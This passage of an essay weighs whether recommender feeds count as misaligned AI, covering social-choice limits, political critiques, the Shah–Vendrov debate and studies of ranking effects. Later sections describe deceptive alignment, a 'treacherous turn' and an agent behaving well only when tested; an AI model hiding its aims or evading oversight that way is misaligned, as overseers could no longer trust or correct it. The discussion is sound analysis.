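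The oldest difficulty is that group preferences can run in a circle. Suppose that parents, retirees and students use a feed in equal numbers. From most to least preferred, parents rank friends' posts, news, entertainment; retirees rank news, entertainment, friends' posts; and students rank entertainment, friends' posts, news. Two thirds of users then prefer friends' posts to news (parents and students), two thirds prefer news to entertainment (parents and retirees), and two thirds prefer entertainment to friends' posts (retirees and students). Whatever the platform shows most of, two thirds of its users would prefer the same alternative. Korinek and Balwit trace the puzzle to Condorcet in 1785, and cite Kenneth Arrow's 1950 proof that, under modest conditions, every rule for combining individual rankings runs into such trouble unless one person dictates the result.

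A platform can avoid the circle by measuring how much each option benefits each person, but then it has to choose how to combine the benefits, and data about users can't settle that choice. Suppose one ranking gives three groups of users welfare scores of 9, 9 and 2, and another gives each group 6. A utilitarian rule, which adds the scores, selects the first ranking because its total is 20 rather than 18, even though it leaves one group badly off. A Rawlsian rule, which maximises the welfare of whoever is worst off, selects the second because its lowest score is 6 rather than 2.

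Kasy accepts all of this mathematics. In his 2024 paper he asks people who assess AI to state each person's gains and losses and combine them openly, using what economists call a social welfare function. He objects that AI's objectives are chosen by whoever controls the data, computing power, expertise and energy needed to build it. He calls these resources the means of prediction.

Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, go further and deny that the values at stake always fit on a common scale. They write about AI in general and mention social media only in passing. They distinguish normative uncertainty, where the right standard exists but the system has yet to learn it, from normative indeterminacy, where people have not yet formed a standard or a consensus for the system to learn. They hold that researchers in value alignment treat indeterminacy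 as uncertainty, assuming that a description of what people value already exists and that a good enough method could learn it.

Philosophers illustrate vagueness with a heap of sand that loses one grain at a time. Some hold that an exact number of grains separates a heap from a non-heap, although nobody knows it. Dobbe and colleagues see the same confidence that an exact answer exists in researchers, including Russell, who try to infer people's true preferences from their behaviour, and in Mark Zuckerberg's bet that a mathematical law governs "who and what we all care about". They answer that behaviour can be hard to observe, and that watching it closely enough may itself amount to surveillance or manipulation.

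Others hold that no such boundary exists in the world and that no single scheme can capture everyone's values. People who take this view of AI tend to reject systems altogether, as in the campaigns against facial recognition, but Dobbe and colleagues doubt that refusal alone can produce a fairer society. On a third view, a heap is whatever a community agrees to call one. Dobbe and colleagues place research on algorithmic fairness here, since it has many competing definitions of fairness, and object that it leaves disagreements between communities for someone else to settle. They want developers to use all of these kinds of feedback, because each captures something the others miss.

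Dobbe and colleagues then borrow an idea from the philosopher Ruth Chang. A hard choice is one between options that are on a par, which means they matter to a similar degree but neither is better and they aren't equal. Chang had in mind one person deciding about their own life, but Dobbe and colleagues apply the idea to groups with different interests and unequal power. This makes the choice political, because the group that gets its way also decides what counts as a good result for the rest.

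Such choices recur throughout development. Dobbe and colleagues describe a dilemma for each of four stages, and the examples below show what each dilemma might mean for a feed.

| Stage | Dilemma | Possible example in a feed |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what the system is for | Hearing more people or reaching a decision | Whether people who never open the app get a say in the ranking |
| Choosing what the model represents | Leaving something out or representing it badly | Whether to predict regret when the only evidence is an occasional survey |
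| Optimising and testing | Meeting the specification or working well in use | Whether a ranking passes if it meets its target but creators learn to exploit it |
| Putting it into use | Exit or voice | Whether someone who dislikes the ranking can leave, or can get it changed |

On this argument, developers can't properly make these choices for everyone else, so they need channels for dissent. Dobbe and colleagues define dissent as deliberate feedback that falls outside the range of earlier inputs and challenges the basis of the consensus. A user can mark a post "not interested" and the platform's model will learn from it, but there is no button for objecting to ranking by predicted engagement, and every tap becomes more engagement data. If dissent persists, Dobbe and colleagues want developers to keep open the option of not building the system. They conclude that deliberation is both the means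 and the goal of AI safety.

The weakest step in the argument is the inference from vague values to the limits of mathematics, because a model doesn't need to rank every option. Korinek and Balwit propose that society's preferences form a partial ordering: nearly everyone may agree that A is better than B and better than C, while nobody can rank B against C for the group as a whole. A system is then socially aligned if it never contradicts the rankings on which people broadly agree. For a feed, this standard would presumably rule out some orderings of content that almost everyone would reject. But it gives no guidance on disputed cases, such as how much angry political argument to show. Korinek and Balwit leave those to governance, meaning that societies have to resolve the conflict and write norms. They also expect larger groups to agree on less, which is a serious limit for a feed with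 billions of users.

The political conclusion therefore holds even if Dobbe and colleagues are wrong about parity, because it requires only that people want different things from a feed and that one of them sets the weights. Facebook made this kind of choice when it decided how much weight to give a reshare.

### Asking the people affected

Alignment researchers' practical reply is to let the people affected take part. Stray and his co-authors proposed this for recommenders, citing a volunteer food delivery service as a precedent. Dobbe and colleagues want something similar but warn that organisations increasingly co-opt participatory methods and strip them of their content. Autor reports that Kasy wants citizens to have more than the "mere consulting role" they get in participatory design, where powerful interests often overrule them.

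Participation therefore answers the objection only if its results bind the company. At the food delivery service, the results fed directly into the software's decisions. A platform that surveys its users and then sets the weights itself gives up no control. Users could in principle discipline such a platform by leaving, but Dobbe and colleagues observe that people's growing dependence on social media has made leaving harder, which gives users more need of a voice.

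Binding participation has its own difficulties. Stanford Ethics in Society, reporting on a workshop that the philosopher Seth Lazar helped to organise, notes that much AI safety work leaves out community advocacy groups and that nobody has settled what role they should have. Participants wanted a way for the public to stay engaged with the rules used to fine-tune AI models, as citizens engage with a constitution through lawsuits and civil disobedience. Kasy suggests sortition, in which randomly chosen citizens deliberate as a jury does, and liquid democracy, in which people vote on each question or lend their vote to someone they trust. He says he offers no detailed blueprint. Neither idea removes the circular preferences described above, since a jury also has to combine its members' rankings. A jury may still have an advantage over a formula, because its members can change one another's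 minds before they vote.

### What talk of alignment does to the debate

Kasy calls the effect of misleading stories about AI "ideological obfuscation". In his account, when people present a harm as an optimisation error, or as a fight between humans and machines, they stop asking who gains and who loses. Presenting it as a technical matter for experts makes democratic control seem impossible, and presenting AI's development as inevitable makes trying to change it seem pointless. Kasy (2026), in *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI*, attributes the assumption of inevitability to both the optimists and those who expect catastrophe.

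Kasy argues that work on AI ethics often tries to convince engineers and managers to behave better, but that their good intentions have limited effect because their employers have to make profits. He would instead persuade people who can put pressure on those profits, such as unions, consumer advocates, journalists, judges and legislators, through strikes, boycotts, bad publicity, lawsuits and regulation. By this reasoning, readers who followed Vendrov and Nixon's advice to work on feeds would have been working with the people least free to change them.

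Raji and Dobbe give an example involving a self-driving car in which a technical description would have misled investigators. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a woman in Arizona while its operator was looking at a phone. This resembles a known research problem called absent supervision, in which a system has to behave safely when nobody is watching. But Uber's managers already had a tool for reviewing what their operators did and rarely used it, and they could have ignored better supervision software too. The National Transportation Safety Board named the company's "inadequate safety culture" as the cause.

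Two other critics, Lazar and Nelson (2023), criticise AI safety in general. Their *Science* article, *AI safety on whose terms?*, called the prevailing technical agenda inadequate and argued that only a sociotechnical approach, which studies a technology together with the people and organisations around it, can limit the dangers of advanced AI. Alondra Nelson had led the White House's work on a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The two wrote just before the first international AI safety summit, when governments were setting their research priorities. They also noted reports that large AI companies were investing heavily in safety research while cutting their "trust and safety" teams, which deal with harms from existing products. This pattern fits the claim that safety research displaces other work, but companies might have cut those teams to save money in any case.

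*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025), a response to the International AI Safety Report, argues that the report confuses safety with reliability. Reliability is a property of a component, such as a model, that engineers can test, whereas safety depends on the whole arrangement of software, people, procedures and organisations. A facial recognition system can work flawlessly for someone who wants to persecute a minority, while aviation stays safe despite imperfect weather forecasts because pilots train for surprises. Dobbe doesn't discuss feeds, but his point applies to them. If outrage holds attention, a feed that predicts engagement more accurately will show people more outrage.

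Dobbe also objects to the safety report's account of harms that users didn't intend. He argues that ordinary users can't be expected to notice a malfunction, and that once developers know one is likely, the harm is foreseeable and they are responsible for it. His best evidence that technical framing shifts power comes from the European Union's AI Act, which relies on product safety standards. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory found that the bodies writing those standards lean heavily towards the technology industry. When legislators turn a political question into a technical standard, the decision moves to committees where companies have the most staff. But he concedes that the report discusses competitive pressure and the gap between what companies and governments know, so his complaint is about emphasis.

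Some of the same criticism came from within the safety community. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who co-wrote *Hard Choices* with two others, worked at and received funding from the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, where Russell and his collaborators developed their approach. On the Effective Altruism Forum, *The problem with the word alignment* raised the concern that talk of alignment "tends to obscure or distort" questions about the corporate, political and bureaucratic forces that shape AI. The post attributes this to the idea of a single Alignment Problem, which merges several distinct problems. Separating them is useful when assessing an engagement-maximising feed. The feed does well on one item in the post's list, solving the problem its designer specified, but may do badly on another, supporting human agency. It has little to do with a third, preventing AI agents from taking over.

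*AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* (2022), also from the forum, argued more simply that people who aren't aligned with each other can hardly share an AI aligned with "humans in general". Its author thought it at least 70% likely that someone had already considered the question elsewhere. Lê Nguyên Hoang's earlier insistence that researchers would have to win over companies belongs with these criticisms, although he saw it as a reason to work on feeds.

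It is unclear how far talk of alignment has diverted attention, because none of these critics compares places, periods or institutions where people used the word with others where they didn't. The Gradient points out that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours ranks technical alignment research as its most valuable path, which presumably affects what some talented graduates do. But they might otherwise have taken jobs in finance or ordinary software, and few would have gone into competition law.

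Widening the definition of AI safety also has critics. In Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, the technology investor Mike Solana complains that people purposely confuse the risk of human extinction with bias in image generators, and that this confusion benefits activists who are good at working within bureaucracies. He offers no more evidence than those he criticises. His complaint shows that both sides can argue about who gains from a definition, but that argument can't settle which definition is better.

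A stronger reason to doubt that alignment talk must push politics aside is that Russell and Kasy both direct attention to the objective. Kasy wants citizens to debate what an AI system maximises, using what data and over what choices, and he thinks they can do so without understanding neural networks. Autor adds that nobody needs to be an automotive engineer to vote on who has right of way at a crossing. Someone who learned from *Human Compatible* that feeds maximise click-through would be well prepared to ask, as Kasy does, who chose that objective, even though Russell spends more effort on how machines could learn a better one.

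Autor also asks whether Kasy's arguments are specific to AI or apply to concentrated corporate power in general, and finds that the book doesn't fully answer. Autor thinks AI is distinctive because companies have enclosed a commons, the writing and pictures that people put online for free. This explains more about language models than about outrage in feeds, since newspapers sold outrage long before ranking models existed. If the problem with feeds is the selling of attention, media law and competition policy may help more than AI research. That would strengthen the objection about corporate power but make AI less central to it.

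### Extending alignment to institutions

Recent authors have responded to this objection by broadening the concept of alignment to include companies. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, uses the economics of delegation to identify three axes along which alignment can fail. The objective may be a poor proxy, the people in charge may be unable to see what the system is doing, or the system may serve some principals (the parties it acts for) at the expense of others. Success on one axis doesn't guarantee success on the others. For example, a feed could pursue exactly the objective its company intended, in full view of auditors, and still favour shareholders over users.

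The axes also interact. In predictive policing, biased arrest records are a bad proxy for crime, and the communities they harm most are the least able to correct them. LaCroix concludes that alignment is a problem of governance as well as engineering, which institutions can manage but no design can solve. LaCroix therefore asks whether a system is aligned enough, "for whom, and at what cost". LaCroix still sees a role for technical work but otherwise agrees with most of what Raji and Dobbe had argued.

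In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) accept this objection for recommenders in particular. They write that a system perfectly aligned with its operator's intentions can still lead to bad outcomes if the operator's goals conflict with other people's, and their leading example is feeds. Ivan Vendrov, one of the co-authors, had earlier joined Nixon in relying on companies to adopt a good measure, but the newer paper calls for changing AI systems and the institutions around them at the same time.

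Edelman and colleagues argue that information about values is lost as it passes from users to companies and markets. A user wants meaningful connection, but the recommender measures engagement, the company tracks daily active users, and the market responds to quarterly revenue. They blame incentives at one level for distorting values at the next, along with the difficulty of expressing collective goals and the slowness of democratic correction. They also blame the way researchers represent values. A preference ordering records that someone chose to keep scrolling, but not whether they did so out of interest, social pressure or compulsion. When communities disagree about free speech and moderation, it records their opposite rankings but not the reasons that might let them reach agreement.

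Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which would separate lasting values from passing impulses and represent shared norms and the reasons behind them. This partly answers the complaint in *Hard Choices*, since people can revise reasons through argument, unlike a list of clicks. They describe such models as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. They also warn that "sociotechnical alignment" could become an umbrella term that gives developers and policymakers little guidance. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* is more hopeful about a broad approach, and finds much overlap in what the two camps want despite their past conflicts.

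These replies concede the objection's points about whether feeds malfunction and whose values they serve, but keep the word "alignment". They come closer to answering the charge of diverting attention, because a researcher who studies regulators and markets under the name of alignment isn't ignoring them. But full-stack alignment still puts much of its effort into representing values better, which helps most where companies act badly because they lack information. A platform with a thick model of value could tell friendship from compulsive scrolling. If the scrolling brought in more revenue, the platform would still need a reason to act on the difference. Edelman and colleagues look for that reason in new economic mechanisms and democratic regulation, which Kasy emphasized from the start.

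## The objection that recommenders are a poor model of superhuman AI

Extending alignment to companies and regulators may improve feeds, but it offers less to people who mainly worry about a machine more capable than any human. Vendrov and Nixon had urged those people to work on feeds, arguing that the lessons would carry over to such machines. Rohin Shah, the AI safety researcher whose criticism led them to qualify their essay, doubts that much would carry over. He gave his reasons in 2021, in a post on the Alignment Forum and in comments below the essay. Some are about how recommenders work and others are about where a person's effort does the most good, so a reader can reject one and still accept the rest.

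### Planning or repetition

Shah thinks the core feature of AI alignment is that the system acts deliberately and plans in situations nobody has seen before. He doesn't think recommenders do this, so he expects little of the work on them to carry over to AI alignment.

Vendrov, who comments on the Effective Altruism Forum as IvanVendrov, called this "the real crux". He replied that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning, a small but growing fraction of all recommenders, can generate and carry out complex, novel sequences of actions towards an objective. He added that they regularly face new situations because platforms run them in a changing world, whereas alignment researchers more often used toy environments.

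Shah asked how Vendrov knew this. In most cases of reinforcement learning he knew of, Shah wrote, it seemed better to think of the system as "repeating things that worked well in the past". He said the largest projects might be exceptions, and named AlphaZero, which mastered chess and Go by playing against itself, and OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, which played complex video games. Vendrov's comment did not name a recommender that plans in this way.

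The viewer in the earlier example can be shown another cooking video or the first episode of a lurid serial. A system that counts a whole week's viewing might favour the serial because it has already shown serials to thousands of people and they watched more. Or it might use a model of how people form habits to predict that a serial nobody has yet watched would hook this viewer. The viewer sees the same feed either way. But a system that learns by trial has to hook many people before it settles on the tactic, and it leaves a record each time, so its engineers have a chance to notice. A system that plans could succeed at its first attempt. Safety researchers fear planning for this reason, since a very capable system's first attempt might do irreversible damage.

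Vendrov's remark about new situations is true in the sense that every day brings posts and events the model has never processed. But Shah was talking about new courses of action, and a recommender always chooses which of the available items to show next.

His argument weakens Vendrov and Nixon's case more than Stuart Russell's. Russell's point that even crude software can do harm doesn't depend on a feed being able to plan. Vendrov and Nixon claimed that solutions would transfer between the two kinds of system, which depends on both failing in similar ways.

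Recommenders have also changed since 2021. *The Future is Agentic* (2025), a paper on recommenders built from several AI agents, distinguishes classical systems from newer ones that use language models. In the newer designs, an agent may assist an existing recommender, replace it, or simulate its users. An agent that breaks a request into steps and hands them to other agents fits Vendrov's description much better than a ranking formula does. But that ability comes from the agent's language model, which researchers can study without a recommender feed.

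### Working on the problem directly

Shah thinks that people who want to help with advanced AI should work on it directly, even if some lessons from recommenders carried over. He adds that personal fit rarely changes this, because some kinds of AGI alignment research need the same skills as recommender alignment.

Vendrov and Nixon's own figures support him. They thought about 100 more people could solve a large part of the recommender problem, perhaps all of it, within a few years. At $100,000 a person, that would cost $10 million a year. The 80,000 Hours estimate they relied on, last updated in 2017, put all spending on AI risk at $10 million a year and implied that doubling it would reduce the risk by about 1%. Vendrov and Nixon estimated that aligning recommenders would reduce the risk by 0.01 to 0.1%. On these estimates, the same money would reduce the risk 10 to 100 times as much if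 spent on the problem directly. Work on recommenders could match that only if it solved the whole general problem or cost much less, as in their most optimistic case.

They also scored the problems on 80,000 Hours's logarithmic scale. Work on recommenders scored between 23 and 26 for its effect on AI risk, and AI risk itself scored 27. The ordering follows from how they set up the calculation, so better estimates of the share wouldn't reverse it. Work on recommenders could score higher overall only for someone who also gives a lot of weight to the direct benefit to users.

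One reply to this objection is that feeds can be used to test methods intended for advanced AI. A reader of the essay asked about iterated amplification, a scheme proposed by the researcher Paul Christiano in which people judge hard questions with the help of AI assistants, and their judgments are then used to train a stronger assistant. Vendrov thought the scheme well worth trying on recommenders, because the attempt would show how viable it was in general. Another reader argued that anyone who cares mostly about AGI should insist on methods like this, which are designed to scale. If one became standard in recommenders, many engineers with no interest in safety would help improve it. Solving the problem a little sooner with a method that doesn't scale might lose that chance. This view is in tension with Vendrov and Nixon's hope of bringing aligned recommenders forward by a few years, because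 it implies that a quick success with feeds could be worse than a slow one.

Such a plan also depends on guessing which methods advanced AI will use. Dylan Hadfield-Menell hoped that assistance games might help designers at Facebook, but Shah calls them "math poetry about what we want". Assistance games require explicit probabilities over an enormous range of possible goals, and Shah expects people to build AGI before they have good techniques for that. Hadfield-Menell had conceded something similar. If they are right, a feed built as an assistance game might serve its users well, but researchers might learn little from it about the systems that companies actually build.

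### Whether the field was already crowded

The case for direct work is stronger if many people are already working on recommenders. Vendrov and Nixon estimated that thousands of people worldwide did some work affecting how well recommenders match users' values, but that probably fewer than 100 worked full time on alignment rather than on increasing engagement. They knew of nonprofits trying to change companies' incentives but none working on the technical problem.

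One reader objected that the essay hadn't considered replaceability, or what would happen if a given person didn't take the job. The reader argued that the issue had received so much attention that a newcomer would probably displace somebody who already understood the danger. The reader offered to reconsider if a survey found that many people in the field were ignorant of the risks to well-being or too optimistic about them.

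Lê Nguyên Hoang had come to the opposite conclusion. He had talked to social scientists, teachers, health workers, YouTubers and AI safety researchers, and after about half an hour essentially all of them admitted that they had overlooked the importance of aligning recommenders. This is weak evidence, since he had spent that half hour making the case to them. Hoang and the reader were also talking about different groups. Newspapers can cover a subject widely while few people work on it, and people who already work on feeds can understand the danger without having permission to act on it. If they lack permission, another engineer adds little, and the power objection explains the lack of progress better than a shortage of researchers does.

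### Changes that could backfire

Vendrov and Nixon could still argue that even a small improvement matters when billions of people use a product. Shah agrees about the scale, but he argues that if nobody has identified a clear problem, there is "huge sign uncertainty" about any change, meaning that nobody knows whether its effect will be good or bad.

Suppose a change makes a feed better by one unit for each of N users with probability p, and otherwise makes it worse by one unit. The expected benefit is N(2p − 1). When p is 0.5 this is zero, however large N is, and when p is 0.6 it is only 0.2N. Having more users therefore increases the expected benefit only if the designers can predict better than chance whether a change will help.

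Vendrov called this "closer to a crux" than the question of harm. He thought several changes would be hugely positive in most circumstances, whether or not recommenders had caused any particular problem. He listed training on what users think on reflection afterwards, letting people tell the system in words what they want, and giving researchers access to its internals. Shah's reply below the essay gave five ways these changes could go wrong.

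In one scenario, a company collects as many considered judgments as it can afford, trains a reward model to predict how people would judge something, and then trains the recommender to score well on those predictions. The examples are too few, and the reward model gives high scores to very harmful material unlike anything in its data, such as posts encouraging suicide. In another, the company lets users make requests in ordinary language. They ask for examples of how terrible the other side is, never look for evidence to the contrary, and become far more polarised than they were under the old ranking.

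The reward model's failure is an odd example for Shah to use, because it is the same kind of alignment problem that Vendrov and Nixon wanted to study on feeds. The system has to apply a few careful judgments to many cases, and it fails in the cases they don't cover. The request box fails differently, because it gives people what they ask for and the damage comes from how they use it. A better model of their wishes would not prevent that damage.

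Platforms can also test a change before releasing it to everyone, which weakens the argument about sign. If p is 0.5 but a trial reveals the true direction 90% of the time, a company that adopts only the changes that pass can expect a benefit of 0.4N. If the trial is right only half the time, the expected benefit is zero, and a trial that measures engagement may be no better than that at detecting whether people are better off. The argument therefore depends on whether anyone has a good measure of the harm or benefit.

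Shah reviewed the four sources that the essay's opening cited as evidence of harm. Two were news articles, which he disregards on principle. One paper studied what users believed about Facebook's algorithm, and another linked phones to reduced cognitive capacity without showing that recommenders were responsible rather than, say, email. Vendrov answered that he had come to the same view over the previous year, and that he should have stated the uncertainty and given the harms less prominence.

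Shah left open whether feeds do serious harm ("who knows if there's a major problem"). He wouldn't defer to people who study recommenders because, as far as he could tell, they had all become interested through the bad arguments. The same suspicion could apply to researchers who study AI takeover, most of whom presumably began because they found the case for it convincing. Shah thought it plausible but unproven that ranking for engagement causes polarisation as a side effect, but he was confident that people could eventually build tools designed for persuasion if they tried.

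Shah did praise one piece of work on feeds, Stray's *Designing Recommender Systems to Depolarize* (2021). Stray accepts that social media doesn't seem to be a main driver of polarisation at the level of whole countries, but treats it as a useful place to intervene. The aim is to make conflict more constructive without suppressing it. This approach avoids much of the uncertainty about whether a change helps or harms, because people can check the change against a specific problem, and it needs no claim about superhuman AI.

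Shah also asked why altruists should expect to do better than the companies' own staff. He answered that altruists have an advantage where a company's incentives differ from what is good and the difference has real consequences. So an analogy sceptic and a power critic can agree about where outsiders are useful, though Shah wasn't convinced that feeds were such a case.

### Crying wolf, and succeeding too well

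Other worries concern what people will later believe about AI. The blogger Scott Alexander raised one in his 2020 review of *Human Compatible*. He admired how normal Russell had made the danger of superintelligence sound, and thought this was partly because the book used problems readers already believed in, including deepfakes, biased algorithms, lost jobs and radicalising feeds. Alexander found some of these worrying and others overblown. On feeds, he mentioned a study which found that social media use did not increase support for right-wing populism, though he noted that it was only correlational. He also mentioned then-recent work suggesting that YouTube's algorithm did not tend to radicalise viewers.

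Alexander then imagined people in 2040 asking why they should believe AI scientists about superintelligence when the same scientists had once worried about deepfakes. He asked whether safety advocates might cry wolf too often and lose their credibility just before they needed it, but he mostly thought not. He wrote that society hardly ever punishes people for having been wrong, so Russell's approach was probably a brilliant strategy with no downsides. He still had a "visceral 'ick' reaction" to being associated with claims that might not be accurate. He also granted that a careful reader would see that Russell acknowledged most of the objections, and that Russell might simply be describing how he himself had come to worry.

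The argument is weak as a prediction about reputations, even in its author's version, but it works better as advice about evidence. Someone who fears advanced AI because they believe recommender feeds radicalised a generation may lose that fear on learning that the feeds didn't, even though the case for fearing advanced AI never depended on that claim. Vendrov and Nixon's correction shows why it is safer not to rely on such claims. They could withdraw what they had said about harm without giving up their main argument.

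Vendrov and Nixon worried that success with recommenders could create false confidence in more capable AI. They considered public resistance to AI in criminal sentencing, financial trading and medicine healthy, and expected it to fade if people came to see their recommenders as empathetic, transparent and robust. If the methods used on recommenders then failed on more capable systems, the result could be a gradual loss of human control or a "treacherous turn", in which a system that behaved well while it was weak turns against people once it is strong enough. Their main uncertainties included whether this risk made the whole project harmful and whether anyone could prevent it.

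The scenario assumes that recommenders remain the most influential AI systems in most people's lives. That was a fair assumption in 2019, but chatbots now probably have more influence on how much people trust AI. The assumption that alignment methods can work on feeds and fail on later systems is harder to dismiss, because the superhuman AI people fear has properties that would make the methods' success on feeds weaker evidence that they will work on it.

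### What a recommender lacks

*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* describes the agent that worries researchers who want to avoid an AI takeover. The agent is smarter than its overseers and pursues a state of the world they would not want, so it has a reason to hide its objective until they can no longer interfere. Researchers call this possibility deceptive alignment. A conventional recommender differs from this agent in at least four ways.

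| | The feared agent | A conventional recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Can do most things people can do, and many of them better | Predicts reactions to items and puts the items in order |
| Model of its overseers | Knows that people train and test it, and can adjust its behaviour to suit | Predicts what users will do, with no model of the engineers who test it |
| Reach | Can use computers, money and people to get what it is after | Affects the world only through what it shows |
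| Outputs | May be too complex for any person to evaluate | A person can evaluate each item, though not every feed |

A recommender has no model of its overseers, and this matters most for testing. When engineers try a new ranking on 1% of users, they can expect it to treat the other 99% the same way, apart from ordinary differences between groups. An agent that can tell a test from real use might behave well only because it is being tested. This difference also limits what researchers can learn from working on robustness against attack, the first of Vendrov and Nixon's shared problems. Attacks on a recommender come from outside, so defending against them is good practice for defending any AI system against people, but much less useful practice for cases where the system itself is the adversary.

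Recommenders and superhuman agents both face a shortage of good human judgments, but the last row of the table limits this similarity. Careful judgments about a feed take effort, but people can make them, for instance by looking back over a month's viewing. With a superhuman agent, even a careful judgment may be wrong, because nobody understands the plan well enough to assess it, and extending a few wrong judgments to a million cases doesn't help. Some effects of feeds are also hard to evaluate, such as what a ranking does to a country's politics over five years, but that is because they are slow and spread over many people. Social scientists already have methods for studying such effects.

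Reach and competence together determine whether people can correct a system's mistakes. In 2020 Facebook reduced the weight its ranking gave to reshares, and the software had no means of preventing the change. Resistance to such changes comes from people with a stake in the old ranking, such as a sales team or a publisher that depends on viral posts. Recommenders therefore give researchers no example of an AI that resists being shut down, though researchers may learn something from them about shutting down a profitable system.

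### What it shares

A recommender and a superhuman AI could both pursue a learned proxy, since engineers can't write down what is good for a user or what humans value. Both also operate at a scale where even rare failures happen often. If one feed in a million contains something disastrous, a platform that serves two billion feeds a day serves 2,000 disastrous ones daily, and a small trial would probably find none.

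Recommenders influence their own feedback, because people can click only on what the system shows them. *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021) argues that systems trained over a long horizon have incentives to manipulate what users want, and that even those trained over a short horizon can shift users' preferences in undesirable ways. Similarly, a language model that learns from people's approval can affect whether they approve.

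These similarities make feeds a reasonable source of lessons about choosing objectives, watching for slow side effects and distrusting feedback that the system has shaped. Those lessons have little bearing on an agent that hides its aims, which Shah thinks is the main concern of alignment. An estimate that feeds contain 1 to 10% of the general problem could be correct even if the most dangerous part is missing from them.

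### Views from 2026

In *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński argue that work on social harms can sometimes make an AI takeover more likely. This goes further than Shah, who thinks such work contributes little to preventing one. A takeover would require competent AI, whereas many social harms come from incompetence, such as repeating falsehoods found in the training data. Making a system better informed may reduce those harms but also make it more aware of its own situation, which would help it deceive its overseers. Their argument is conceptual, and they leave it to future experiments to measure how often the conflict arises. They also accept that some work serves both aims, including filtering training data and having outsiders evaluate models.

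A 2025 study by Roytburg and Miller found that researchers in AI ethics and in AI safety mostly cite work from their own field. This is a practical obstacle for anyone who hopes to apply lessons from recommenders to more advanced AI, because even a method that would transfer has to reach the people who could use it. Jha and her co-authors recommend separate conference tracks and reviewers for the different meanings of alignment, which might improve the reviewing but would do little to bring the two groups closer.

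Forethought's research note *Design Sketches* (29 January 2026) also argues for better recommenders, but without relying on the analogy with superhuman AI. It proposes feeds that users would still be glad to have seen weeks later, mainly because these would help people make better decisions, including decisions about AI during a period that could shape the long-term future. This answers Shah's point about spillovers, since nothing has to carry over from one kind of system to another. His point about sign still applies, because Forethought concedes that people may struggle to judge what was useful to them and that decisions people endorse can be bad for the world.

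The recommender Forethought describes would also be closer to the superhuman AI people fear than today's feeds are. It would interview its users, keep a model of their preferences and, if they allowed it, recognise their emotional state and the patterns in their day. It would decide when to suggest a walk or a nap instead of another article. Software that can detect when someone is tired or upset could also detect when that person is easiest to influence, and Forethought warns that closely related tools would constrain or manipulate people's choices.

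## Whether ranking algorithms cause the harms attributed to them

People who see feeds as misaligned AI and people who blame corporate power usually agree that ranking does harm, but Rohin Shah doubted it. If he was right, the damage from feeds that Stuart Russell warned about never happened, and Maximilian Kasy's case for democratic control has to rest on people's right to a say rather than on harm. The evidence also matters to sceptics of the analogy with superhuman AI, because Shah's argument that nobody can tell whether a change to a feed will help depends on how well researchers can measure the change's effects.

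The harms attributed to ranking may instead come from phones, from social media however posts are ordered, or from what other people post. To isolate the effect of ranking, researchers have to keep people on the platform and change only what the feed shows them. Every feed has some order, so they also have to choose one for comparison, usually a reverse-chronological feed, which shows the newest posts from followed accounts first. Ranking may also cause some harms but not others. For example, it could fill a feed with hostile posts that annoy people without changing their politics or their mental health.

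### The 2020 election study and the YouTube audits

The best-known evidence that ranking does little political harm is *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), a study conducted with Meta's cooperation around the 2020 US election. The researchers replaced the ranked feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months. These users spent substantially less time on the platforms, but they didn't differ significantly from other users in political knowledge, issue polarisation (how far apart people's positions are) or affective polarisation (how much people dislike supporters of the other party).

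Switching users to chronological feeds changed several things at once. On both platforms, they saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends and from sources with ideologically mixed audiences. Some of these changes might make people more hostile and others less so, and the effects could cancel out. That explanation is harder to apply to the narrower experiments that academics ran with Meta. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) lists three of them, which cut reshares, demoted like-minded sources and removed political advertisements. None had a detectable effect on polarisation.

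In 2024 Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues challenged the chronological-feed study. They argued that Meta had made emergency changes to its ranking around the election, which reduced the misinformation in users' feeds. If so, the comparison group had a safer feed than Facebook normally provides, and the experiment may have underestimated the normal ranking's effects. The finding most open to this criticism is that ranked feeds contained less untrustworthy content than chronological ones. The criticism also limits the null result on attitudes to one version of the ranking, used while Meta was trying to make it safer, though it doesn't make that result evidence of harm.

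Research on YouTube faced a different difficulty because people choose much of what they watch. Many writers suspected that YouTube's recommendations led viewers down "rabbit holes" to extreme political videos. Counting recommended videos can overstate this effect, because YouTube may recommend videos from extreme channels to people who already subscribe to them. Auditors can separate the influence of recommendations from viewers' own choices by looking at how people reach a channel. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, cite several such studies, which found that people often arrive through subscriptions and links from other sites. These findings weaken the rabbit-hole explanation, but recommendations may still play a smaller role, because a viewer may have discovered a channel through one before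 subscribing.

### Hostile content and what users want

Milli and her co-authors designed their own audit of Twitter to address the same difficulty. In February 2023, they collected, for each of 806 American users, the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order. The comparison accounts for whom people follow, and the ratings show whether users wanted what the ranking added.

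Milli and colleagues found that ranked tweets expressed more hostility towards the reader's political opponents than chronological ones did, by 0.24 standard deviations. If ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen ranked tweet would be more hostile than a randomly chosen chronological one about 57 times in 100. The gap was bigger for anger, at 0.47 standard deviations (63 times in 100), and the anger gap reached 0.75 among political tweets. Readers also felt worse about their opponents after reading the ranked tweets, by 0.17 standard deviations. When the language model GPT-4 rated the tweets' content, the differences were in the same direction.

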